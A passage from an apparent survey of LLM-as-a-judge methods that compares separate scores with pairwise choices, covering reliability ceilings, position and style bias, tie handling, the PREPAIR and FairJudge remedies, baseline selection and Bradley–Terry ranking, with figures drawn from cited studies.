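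reliability = V_s / (V_s + error variance)

Adding questions shrinks every term except V_sj/n_j, which doesn't contain n_q. With one judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed V_s/(V_s + V_sj), however many questions are used. On questions from MT-Bench, that limit was 0.600 for the full panel, while researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. Averaging over judges divides V_sj by the number of judges, so two judges would raise the limit to 0.75 and three to 0.82.

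Three members of the panel lower these figures artificially. One was a deliberately weak judge, one an outdated model, and one a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. These are the ceilings for a single judge with and without them:

| Source of questions | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
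| Questions chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |

With current judges, scoring is good enough on three of the four sets. The ceiling also depends on the prompt. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes at once, but earlier evidence suggests that the reference answers caused much of the improvement.

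### Judges disagree less when they choose

Anand then ran a smaller test with direct choices. Four unnamed judges compared answers from 12 systems against those from GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. With incomplete data removed, the variation between systems was 0.0801 and the disagreement between judges about systems was 0.0011. This puts the ceiling for one judge at 0.0801/(0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986, with a plausible range from 0.934 to 1. Without the models from 2023, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

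The large difference between 0.986 and the scoring results overstates the advantage of direct choice for two reasons. First, the scoring test had 42 systems and up to nine judges, so the two forms were not tested on the same task. Second, some of the disagreement in scores probably comes from the judges' different slopes, which the calculation counts as disagreement about the systems even if the judges rank them in the same order. Direct choices remove most of the difference in slopes, but that difference would not have changed which system either judge thought better.

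Direct choices can have a high ceiling and still fail to separate two similar systems. The ceiling looks so high partly because the systems' win rates ranged widely, from 10% to 87%. Anand calculates the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect as 1.96·√(2 × error variance). With one judge and both orders, it is 19.1 percentage points of win rate for 30 questions and 10.1 for 500. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to about 9, because the error variance of 0.0011 from disagreement would remain. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was less than even that, at 7.0 points.

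Direct choice also introduced position bias, which separate scoring avoids. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The effect varied widely between systems and reached 25 points for one. Showing the answers in only one order could therefore introduce an error larger than the typical published improvement.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In a test on news summaries, Anand increased the number of articles from 10 to 50 and the number of judges from one to nine. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The direct-choice test had no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the judges' near-unanimous choices were also better.

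### Better order or better placement?

Direct choices could match human decisions better than scores do without ranking the items any better. Huang and Zhou (2026) found such a case in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. GPT-4o-mini judged 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In one version it scored each paper from 1 to 10, and in another it chose the better of two papers, about ten times per paper. An Elo rating then turned the choices into scores on the same scale.

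The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for separate scores and 0.410 for direct choices, a difference well within chance. But when papers needed a 6 to be accepted, separate scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while direct choices rejected 66.4%. Separate scoring rejected so few because the judge gave 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8.

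Huang and Zhou then moved the pass mark for each method so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did. On all 11,513 scored submissions, agreement with the reviewers' decisions rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for separate scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For direct choices it was 0.079. Comparison had appeared better because of where the scores fell relative to the original pass mark. Part of that apparent advantage came from the conversion of Elo ratings, which stretches them from 1 to 10 regardless of how highly the judge rates the papers.

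Scores also did better than direct choices when both used the same number of calls. When the researchers scored each paper five times and averaged the results, the correlation with reviewers rose from 0.396 for one run to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for direct choices. A better statistical method than Elo might have improved the direct-choice result a little, since Elo ratings depend on the order in which the results come in.

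GPT-4o-mini was still not a good reviewer. Rejecting every paper would have been right more often than any of its methods with the score-based pass mark. The other two judges were even weaker, and different forms worked best for them. GPT-OSS-120B did best when it scored five papers together, with a correlation of 0.338. Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.140 with its best method, a tournament of direct choices, which had failed almost completely with GPT-4o-mini.

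The result may not fully apply to two answers to the same question. If the answers give different lengths for the Moon's orbit, a judge can notice the disagreement and consider which is right. Two papers on unrelated subjects offer far fewer such clues, so seeing them together helps the judge less.

### Averaged scores against many comparisons

Political scientists have a similar problem when they place texts on a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested how five open judges rated fear of immigration in survey replies, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in speeches to congressional committees.

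Plain scores on a scale from 1 to 9 bunched on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Direct choices produced better measurements than these plain scores, as in the early studies. But when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, the scores mostly produced better measurements than direct choices. The table gives rank correlations with scales built from human comparisons for four of the judges, when the prompt included five worked examples.

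| Judge | Fear, scores | Fear, choices | Ads, scores | Ads, choices | Speeches, scores | Speeches, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Averaged scores were at least as good as direct choices in all twelve cases. This is a strong result for scoring, because each text needed only one score but took part in 20 to 38 comparisons on average. The human scales also came from comparisons, which, if anything, should have favoured the judges' direct choices.

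When picking the better of two texts, the largest judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed with people on 77%, 81% and 67% of pairs in the three tasks, whichever form it used. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with scores, by 1, 7 and 7 points. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that small judges handled direct choices badly. It doesn't match GPT-4o's better results with direct choices on RewardBench, perhaps because the question here, "which text is more negative?", already sets a single, clear criterion.

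Scores were less good at showing how far apart the texts were. A judge can rank texts correctly and still bunch them at one end of the scale. For Qwen-2.5-72B, direct choices gave smaller errors than scores on the immigration replies (0.16 against 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the speeches (0.19 against 0.29), but slightly larger errors on the advertisements.

Licht and colleagues also trained small models. The most successful, DeBERTa-v3-large, was trained on pairs in which people had chosen one text, but it then scored each text alone. With 2,000 training pairs, its correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, about as good as the best prompted judge on the first two tasks and better on the third. The same model needed more data when trained on scores. So the best form for collecting human judgments need not be the form the trained judge uses to answer.

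### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems write several answers to a question and use a judge to pick one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge can look good on average and still pick badly. In that study, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole set, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from differences in answer quality between questions, which don't help a judge choose between answers to the same question.

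Landesberg measures success by recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average, so a judge that picks the second-best answer does worse than chance. Over the 5,000 questions, GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers on the 101-point scale, and two-thirds of the pairs tied.

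In a second test, GPT-5 chose directly between the answers, with a tie option, on 7,000 pairs that it had also scored. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had scored the two answers equally although their reference scores differed. When choosing directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of those pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell apart many answers that it had scored equally.

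This is a large advantage for direct choice, but it is measured against single written scores. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score each answer five times and averaged the results, the share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share on which it picked the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties by averaging helped GPT-5 much less than it helped the judges in Wang and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different methods of averaging.

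Direct choice then did worse at finding the best of four answers. For each question, the judge compared all six possible pairs, and the answer with the best record counted as its pick.

| Judge | Questions | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores did so much better here than in the main test that the two sets of questions can't be comparable. The judge made only six calls for six pairs, so it saw each pair in one order, and position bias may have lowered its accuracy.

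The choice of judge can matter as much as the form. On a shared sample of 500 questions with four answers each, separate scores from Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6% of the possible improvement, Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8%, GPT-4.1-mini 43.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7% and GPT-5.2 69.4%. The judges ranked in almost the same order by how well their scores correlated with the reference scores among answers to the same question, from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2. A team that must use scores can measure this correlation on a small labelled sample and learn more from it than from agreement over the whole set.

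## When scores and choices disagree, which should be believed?

Neither scores nor direct choices are always right. Separate scores are usually more reliable when the criterion is clear and the worse answer has the more attractive style. On ordinary pairs, strong judges tend to match people's judgments better when they choose directly. In most disagreements, one method gives a tie and the other picks a winner, so the two methods contradict each other less than the overall disagreement rate suggests.

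### How often the forms disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores with direct choices, using answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People and GPT-3.5 scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of answers. People could declare a tie. GPT-3.5 had to pick a winner, but its choice counted as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. Scores and choices disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs for people and 58% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5.

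| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both forms | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both forms | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Scores tie, choice has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Scores have a winner, choice is a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Only the last row shows a direct contradiction. For GPT-3.5, the fourth row mostly measures position bias, because all of the model's ties between answers came from swapping their order. Even so, when scores and choices both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

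The figure for people is hard to interpret because one group of 13 workers gave the scores and another group of 13 made the choices, so some of the disagreement is between people. When everyone used direct choice, one person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Counted the same way, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because each side of the table combines three people's judgments, which should be steadier than one person's. But it suggests that much of the 59% disagreement would have appeared even if both groups had used the same form.

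That explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5, which gave both kinds of verdict itself at temperature 0. GPT-4 did only a little better in a smaller test, with 50% disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues also collected joint scores, which disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Both kinds of score run from 1 to 7, so the difference between numbers and choices can't fully explain the disagreement. Seeing the other answer seems to change what the judge pays attention to, but the direction of that change isn't clear. According to the paper's abstract, people scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing. But in one of the paper's examples, choosers liked a dense answer and found its rival dull, while scorers marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

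Whether people score answers or choose between them can decide which model looks better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to new questions. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, and a random Alpaca answer 33.9%. When people scored the answers instead, the two reward models improved on a random answer by 4.3 and 5.0 points, which is no real difference. Training and testing with the same form of feedback may therefore overstate a model's improvement.

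### Fewer contradictions with averaged scores

Newer LLM judges also give scores that conflict with their choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges score answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions from 1 to 5, and also choose between paired answers shown in both orders. The table shows the share of pairs on which a judge's scores and choices conflicted.

| Judge | Plain scores | Averaged scores | TrustJudge |
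|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

The paper introduces the problem as a lower-scored answer beating a higher-scored one, but its conflict rate also includes every pair on which one form gives a tie and the other a winner. The main results don't separate these ties from real reversals. A scale with only five scores produces many ties, so the rate of real reversals must be lower than these figures, perhaps much lower.

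TrustJudge, the proposed remedy, has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary G-Eval-style averaging already gives most of the benefit, and TrustJudge reduces conflict by at most another 1.6 points. This fits the previous section's finding that averaging narrows the gap between scores and choices mainly by breaking ties.

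Fewer conflicts didn't make the scores much more accurate. On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o's TrustJudge score was closer to the human-checked reference than its plain score in 50.3% of cases. For the smallest Llama judge, the TrustJudge score was closer in 45.4% of cases.

Conflicts were more common when Wang and colleagues asked the judges in *TrustJudge* to assess factual accuracy, coherence and helpfulness separately. Llama-3.1-70B's average conflict rate with plain scores was 52.2%, compared with 23.3% in the main test. The narrower criteria may not explain the increase, because the main test had equal numbers of answers at every score level and so probably contained more pairs with an obvious winner.

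When a score and a direct choice disagree, the choice isn't automatically right, because choices can also contradict one another. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles in LLM judges' choices, where a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To find out whether the score or the choice is wrong, a researcher has to change the answers in a known way and see whether the scores or the choices change accordingly.

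### Giving the losing answer a better style

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how distractor features affect judges' preferences. Four open judge models first compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, using either separate scores from 1 to 7 or direct choices with a tie option. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of three styles: assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrite had to keep every fact and number, including the wrong ones. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

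One question asked how many people boarded a bus at the terminal, given how many got on and off at later stops. The correct answer is 38, but the original answer gave 15. The assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The Moon answer that ends "There is no doubt about this" has the same kind of distractor feature.

On average, direct choices flipped 35–36% of the time and scores 9–10%, with almost no difference between the three styles. Larger judges were no more resistant to flipping overall. When choosing, Llama's large model flipped more often than its small one, while Qwen's large model flipped less often.

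The researchers also tested pairs of equal quality. They wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check. One prompt asked for a portable camera advertisement that was enclosed in double quotation marks, included the word "innovative", and had no more than four words in capitals. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the instructions, then restyled it without breaking any. The judges had to consider only how well each answer followed the formatting instructions, so the right verdict was a tie.

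| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, choices | Ties, scores | Ties, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

When choosing between two answers, the judges almost never declared a tie, although the prompt offered that option. They often picked the restyled answer. An assertive tone worked best on the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured wordier answers. These results are the strongest evidence against treating every direct choice as a sign of a real difference.

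### Does a low flip rate show good judgment?

A low flip rate can mean that style doesn't sway the judge, or that the judge barely responds to any difference between answers. A judge that gives every answer a 6 would tie every pair and never flip, so its flip rate would be even lower than those of the scores in the table.

Tripathi and colleagues partly separated these explanations by making some answers worse. For each prompt, they compared an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. They then made the faulty answer more assertive. When the tone was neutral, the two large judges mostly identified the better answer with both scores and direct choices. With the assertive tone, the accuracy of direct choices fell sharply, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. A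 judge that ignored all differences between the answers would have failed this test, so the scores show some resistance to style.

But the test covers only one style, two judges and faults that a program can detect. The 35% and 9% come from MT-Bench, where answers differ in helpfulness, depth and other qualities that are harder to measure. A judge could notice a missing keyword and still overlook a small difference in quality between two explanations.

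MT-Bench also has no fixed right answer here, since the researchers compared each judge's verdict with its own earlier one. The original answers came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model, rewrote them. It had to leave the facts alone, but it may have made some answers clearer, in which case changing the verdict could be reasonable. A neutral rewrite would show how many verdicts change after any rewording, but the study tested only the three styles.

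How ties are counted may matter more. Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted averages of the scores, which are almost never exactly equal. Yet they define a tie as "identical scores" and report ties on 85–93% of pairs. So many ties seem to require some kind of rounding, but the paper doesn't give a rule for it.

Suppose a judge leans slightly towards the assertive version of two otherwise equal answers:

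| Form | Assertive answer | Plain answer | Tie | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, probabilities | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Assertive answer wins |
| Scores, unrounded | 6.8 | 6.6 | – | Assertive answer wins |
| Scores, rounded | 7 | 7 | – | Tie |

The judge has the same small bias in every row, but rounding hides it in the last one. If the researchers rounded the scores, some of the difference between 9% and 35% could arise because a score-based verdict needs a larger gap to change. If they didn't round them in the flip test, the 9% is more impressive, because any shift that put the loser ahead would have counted. A fairer test would set a minimum margin in both forms so that they produce a winner equally often on ordinary pairs.

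Pairs that tie before the rewrite cause a similar problem because they have no losing answer to restyle. Leaving them out would remove many of the closest pairs from the scoring test but few from the direct-choice test. Position bias flips close pairs most easily, and style bias should do the same.

The researchers also measured how a confident tone affects a ranking. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked the models again. The three models rose considerably when the ranking used direct choices from Llama-3.3-70B, but the changes were smaller when it used scores.

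This shows that a developer could improve a model's place on a leaderboard by changing its tone. The result is less convincing as evidence for scores, because the score-based ranking put GPT-4 in the bottom three of the six, below Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 was much the stronger model, so the ranking that changed less was already a poor one. The two tests also altered different models, because the bottom three included Alpaca-13B with choices and GPT-4 with scores. The sizes of the changes therefore aren't directly comparable.

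For these judges, separate scores followed a checkable criterion better than direct choices did when style favored the answer that did worse on that criterion. This doesn't establish that scores are more reliable in general. The study excluded GPT judges, partly because GPT models had written or rewritten the answers, and it didn't test judges that reason before giving a verdict. It also didn't have judges score both answers together, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from using numbers or from seeing one answer at a time.

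### Analysing each answer alone before choosing

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. It uses LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical uses and several more, without developing any of them.

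On these pairs, separate scores beat direct choices with all five judges in the main comparison. On MT-Bench, whose answers were not designed to mislead, direct choices did better with all four GPT judges, by 5 to 17 points. The fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with scores on both sets, much like the small judges in the previous section.

Ties explain part of the MT-Bench result, because the researchers used plain scores there instead of averages. When they checked 358 ordinary pairs without ties, using averaged scores, direct choices still did better by 4 to 12 points. The same judge can therefore do better with direct choices on ordinary pairs but worse with them on misleading ones.

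Jeong and colleagues asked the judges to describe the strengths and weaknesses of each answer before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it chose. The number is approximate because the researchers assessed the explanations themselves, but it suggests that the judges' main problem is weighing faults rather than finding them.

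In their remedy, PREPAIR, the judge first analyses each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the other. It then receives both answers with both analyses and chooses between them. Suppose the task is to differentiate 2x² + 5x, and one answer is a polite sentence ending in 2x + 5 while the other is just "4x + 5". The judge has already written that the polite answer is wrong before it compares the two.

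To check whether separation matters, the researchers also had the judge write the same two analyses in one prompt, with both answers in view. These are the accuracies on the adversarial pairs:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 52.4% | 78.1% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Direct choice | 36.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 85.9% |
| Direct choice after an explanation | 31.7% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 83.1% |
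| Both analyses in one prompt, then choice | 37.6% | 68.7% | 78.4% | 86.2% |
| PREPAIR | 54.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 86.2% |

When GPT-3.5 chose directly, its accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers were misleading it. Asking for an ordinary explanation lowered the accuracy of all four judges. Writing two analyses in one prompt helped only slightly, while writing them separately raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 18 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 10. For these two judges, most of the harm therefore seems to come from seeing the other answer during the analysis. PREPAIR still ends in a direct choice, so choosing without a number isn't the main cause. Using scores also isn't enough to protect a judge that sees both answers, as GPT-4o's joint scores on difficult chat questions showed in the previous section.

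For GPT-4o, PREPAIR made almost no difference to direct choices, raising accuracy from 85.9% to 86.2%, and separate scores were still slightly more accurate. The paper reports an average improvement of 24.48% over six judges, relative to each judge's starting accuracy. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, nearly all of it from the weaker judges. Today's leading judges are much stronger than GPT-4o and may gain even less.

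The method also made some models less accurate on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. It takes three calls to compare one pair, although a researcher comparing many answers can reuse each analysis.

Fixing the criteria in advance may work about as well, since a judge that has already written that a good answer gives one example has less reason to reward an answer for giving six. When GPT-3.5 first listed what a good answer to the question should contain, the accuracy of its direct choices on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost the same as with PREPAIR. Using both methods raised it to 58.3%.

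### Winners between answers with almost equal scores

Factors other than style can also lead a judge to make a choice that the scores don't support. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used answers chosen to be good and close in quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged the pairs. Each judge made 50 choices per pair and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

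The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of choices differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and for more than a quarter of the questions, over 20% did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats this as evidence that asking a judge to choose can make it report a difference that doesn't exist. The paper calls the choices forced, but the judges were allowed to answer with a tie, and on some questions that was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict.

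The title exaggerates the problem. If a judge picked one of two answers at random 50 times, about 44% of its choices would differ from the more common one. For half of the questions, the actual figure was no more than 4% with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4.1-mini. So most of these verdicts were stable preferences, even though the scores were close.

The scores may have been too crude to show those preferences. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. A single score also had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a 9 and an 8 from one run could easily come from equally good answers. When 50 scores are averaged, random variation alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 points, so the observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 probably include some real differences in how the judges rated the answers.

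The study's main statistical test misses such differences. It compares the two models' scores over all 29 questions together and finds no significant difference. But if each model wrote the better answer about half the time, the differences in score would cancel out, even if they were all real.

A stable preference can still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own answers, or the position they appeared in, and the study can't separate these effects. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. If a new wording changes the winner, the original choice is weak evidence of quality, however often the judge repeats it.

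For close pairs like these, the score gap shows that little depends on the choice, but it doesn't help much in deciding which answer is better. It also doesn't show that the answers are equal. In the study of best-of-several selection described earlier, GPT-5 correctly chose the better answer in most of the pairs it had scored equally.

### Training a judge to agree with itself

In another kind of conflict, one answer scores higher but the direct comparison gives a tie. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The task was to shorten a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe" without losing any meaning. Both answers left out the global detail. DeepSeek-V3 scored one answer 6 for losing an important detail and the other 8, treating the same omission as slight. When it compared the two directly, it rated them a tie.

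Here the tie is easier to defend than the scores, because the judge had applied two standards to the same mistake and seeing both answers removed the inconsistency. Translators were similarly inconsistent when they marked a shared error in one translation and missed it in the other. Seeing both answers can distract a judge from the criterion, as in the tests with assertive answers, but it can also help the judge apply the criterion evenly. The judge's explanations often show which has happened. The scores are suspect if the judge gave different penalties for the same fault, while the choice is suspect if the judge named a serious fault in the winning answer and then praised its tone or breadth.

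Yang and colleagues try to remove such conflicts by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in three stages. The model first learns from examples that contain a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. It then learns to prefer verdicts that don't depend on answer order, length or format. In the last stage, it generates several verdicts on the same material and is rewarded for those that fit both forms.

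The trained judge's scores and choices agreed on 65.5% of the test material, compared with 60.6% for the original model. Larger general models did worse, with 53.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 52.9% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, so size alone evidently doesn't make scores and choices agree. The improvement from training was modest, however, and about a third of the trained judge's verdicts still conflicted. The test material also came from the same process as the training data, which gives the trained judge an advantage.

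The reward doesn't directly measure whether the judge agrees with itself. When the judge chooses between two answers, the reward depends on their reference scores, g₁ and g₂:

reward = 2 if the choice matches the order of g₁ and g₂, and 0 otherwise

If the reference scores are 8 and 6, choosing the first answer earns 2 points, whatever scores the judge would have given. In a separate part of the training, a score earns 2 points, minus one for each point it is off from its reference. Scores and choices come to agree because training moves both towards the same references.

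This is safer than rewarding agreement alone, because a judge that scored every answer 5 and called every pair a tie would agree with itself perfectly and be useless. But the result then depends on the references. If they overrate confident answers, training will teach the judge to overrate them in both its scores and its choices, removing the disagreement that might have revealed the bias.

On a test with human labels, the judge's agreement with people did rise, from 69.6% to 76.8%. It was 74.5% without the last training stage, which was meant to make the forms agree, so that stage accounts for about 2 of the 7 points. The paper doesn't report how consistent the judge was without that stage, so the earlier training may also have produced some of the gain in consistency.

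## How do many judgments become a ranking, and what does each form cost?

Suppose ten models answer one question. Scoring each answer separately takes 10 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 calls, because n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 90. These pairwise counts are the same whether the judge chooses one answer, gives a graded preference, or scores both answers together.

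| Method | Calls for one question | Calls for 500 questions | Extra calls per question for an eleventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 10 | 5,000 | 1 |
| One of the ten as a fixed baseline, both orders | 18 | 9,000 | 2 |
| Sorting, both orders | up to 50 | up to 25,000 | up to 8 |
| All pairs, one order | 45 | 22,500 | 10 |
| All pairs, both orders | 90 | 45,000 | 20 |

A comparison also costs more per call, since the prompt contains two answers. The extra cost matters less if the judge writes an explanation, because providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. In *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, the judge read an average of 2,626 tokens and wrote 1,567 per comparison. The written tokens made up 83% of a bill of about $6.59 for 1,400 comparisons.

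The 90 calls needed to compare all pairs in both orders would be enough to score each answer nine times. If the judge's errors vary randomly from call to call, averaging nine scores cuts their typical size to a third, though any stable bias remains. A fair test of comparisons against scores would give both the same number of calls. Many tests don't. Liusie and colleagues, for example, tested 240 comparisons against 16 scores.

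### Comparing everything with one baseline

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval save judge calls by comparing every model with a fixed baseline and ranking the models by their win rates against it. The judge therefore never compares two of these models directly, and a question helps to separate them only if their results against the baseline differ. If the baseline beats both, the judge's choices don't show which is better.

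In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a ranking loses when each model is compared only with a single baseline. They had five open judge models compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting ranking with the all-pairs ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, gave a ranking that ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently. The worst baseline, OpenAI's o3, gave one that ordered about 21 pairs differently.

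o3 was the strongest model in the set and beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Very weak baselines have the opposite problem, because nearly everything beats them. The judges gave graded preferences, so two models that both lost to o3 could still differ if one lost slightly and the other clearly. Even counting those differences, only 45% of results against o3 helped to separate a typical pair of models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini.

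Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the questions where their results differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting this takes 617 such questions. Getting that many requires 1,372 questions in total with o3 as the baseline and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains. With an average baseline, a statistical test that uses the size of each win needs 930 questions, while one that uses only the direction needs 1,143.

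All-pairs comparison is also an imperfect standard. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a rank correlation of 0.495 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, while the average baseline reached 0.480 with about a tenth of the calls. A baseline of middling strength is therefore a good choice for a large leaderboard, and ten questions were enough to identify the worst candidate baselines. For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, since using an outside baseline would take at least as many calls.

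### Comparing only some pairs

Judging only a sample of the pairs also saves calls. Chatbot Arena has to do this, because visitors vote on whichever two models the site shows them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that raw win rates can then be unfair, since they count a win over a weak model as much as a win over a strong one.

The Bradley–Terry model, familiar from the section on graded preferences, corrects for this by estimating a strength s for each model:

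P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If A beats B in 70% of cases, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap in strength is ln(7/3) = 0.85. If B also beats C in 70% of cases, A is 1.69 ahead of C, and the model predicts that A beats C in about 84% of cases. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer: 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or 49 wins in 58.

An evaluator can check this prediction by comparing A and C directly. Suppose the evaluator compares each pair 100 times and A beats C only 60 times. The usual fitting method picks the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With these strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70, so the fitted strengths are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

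| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% |
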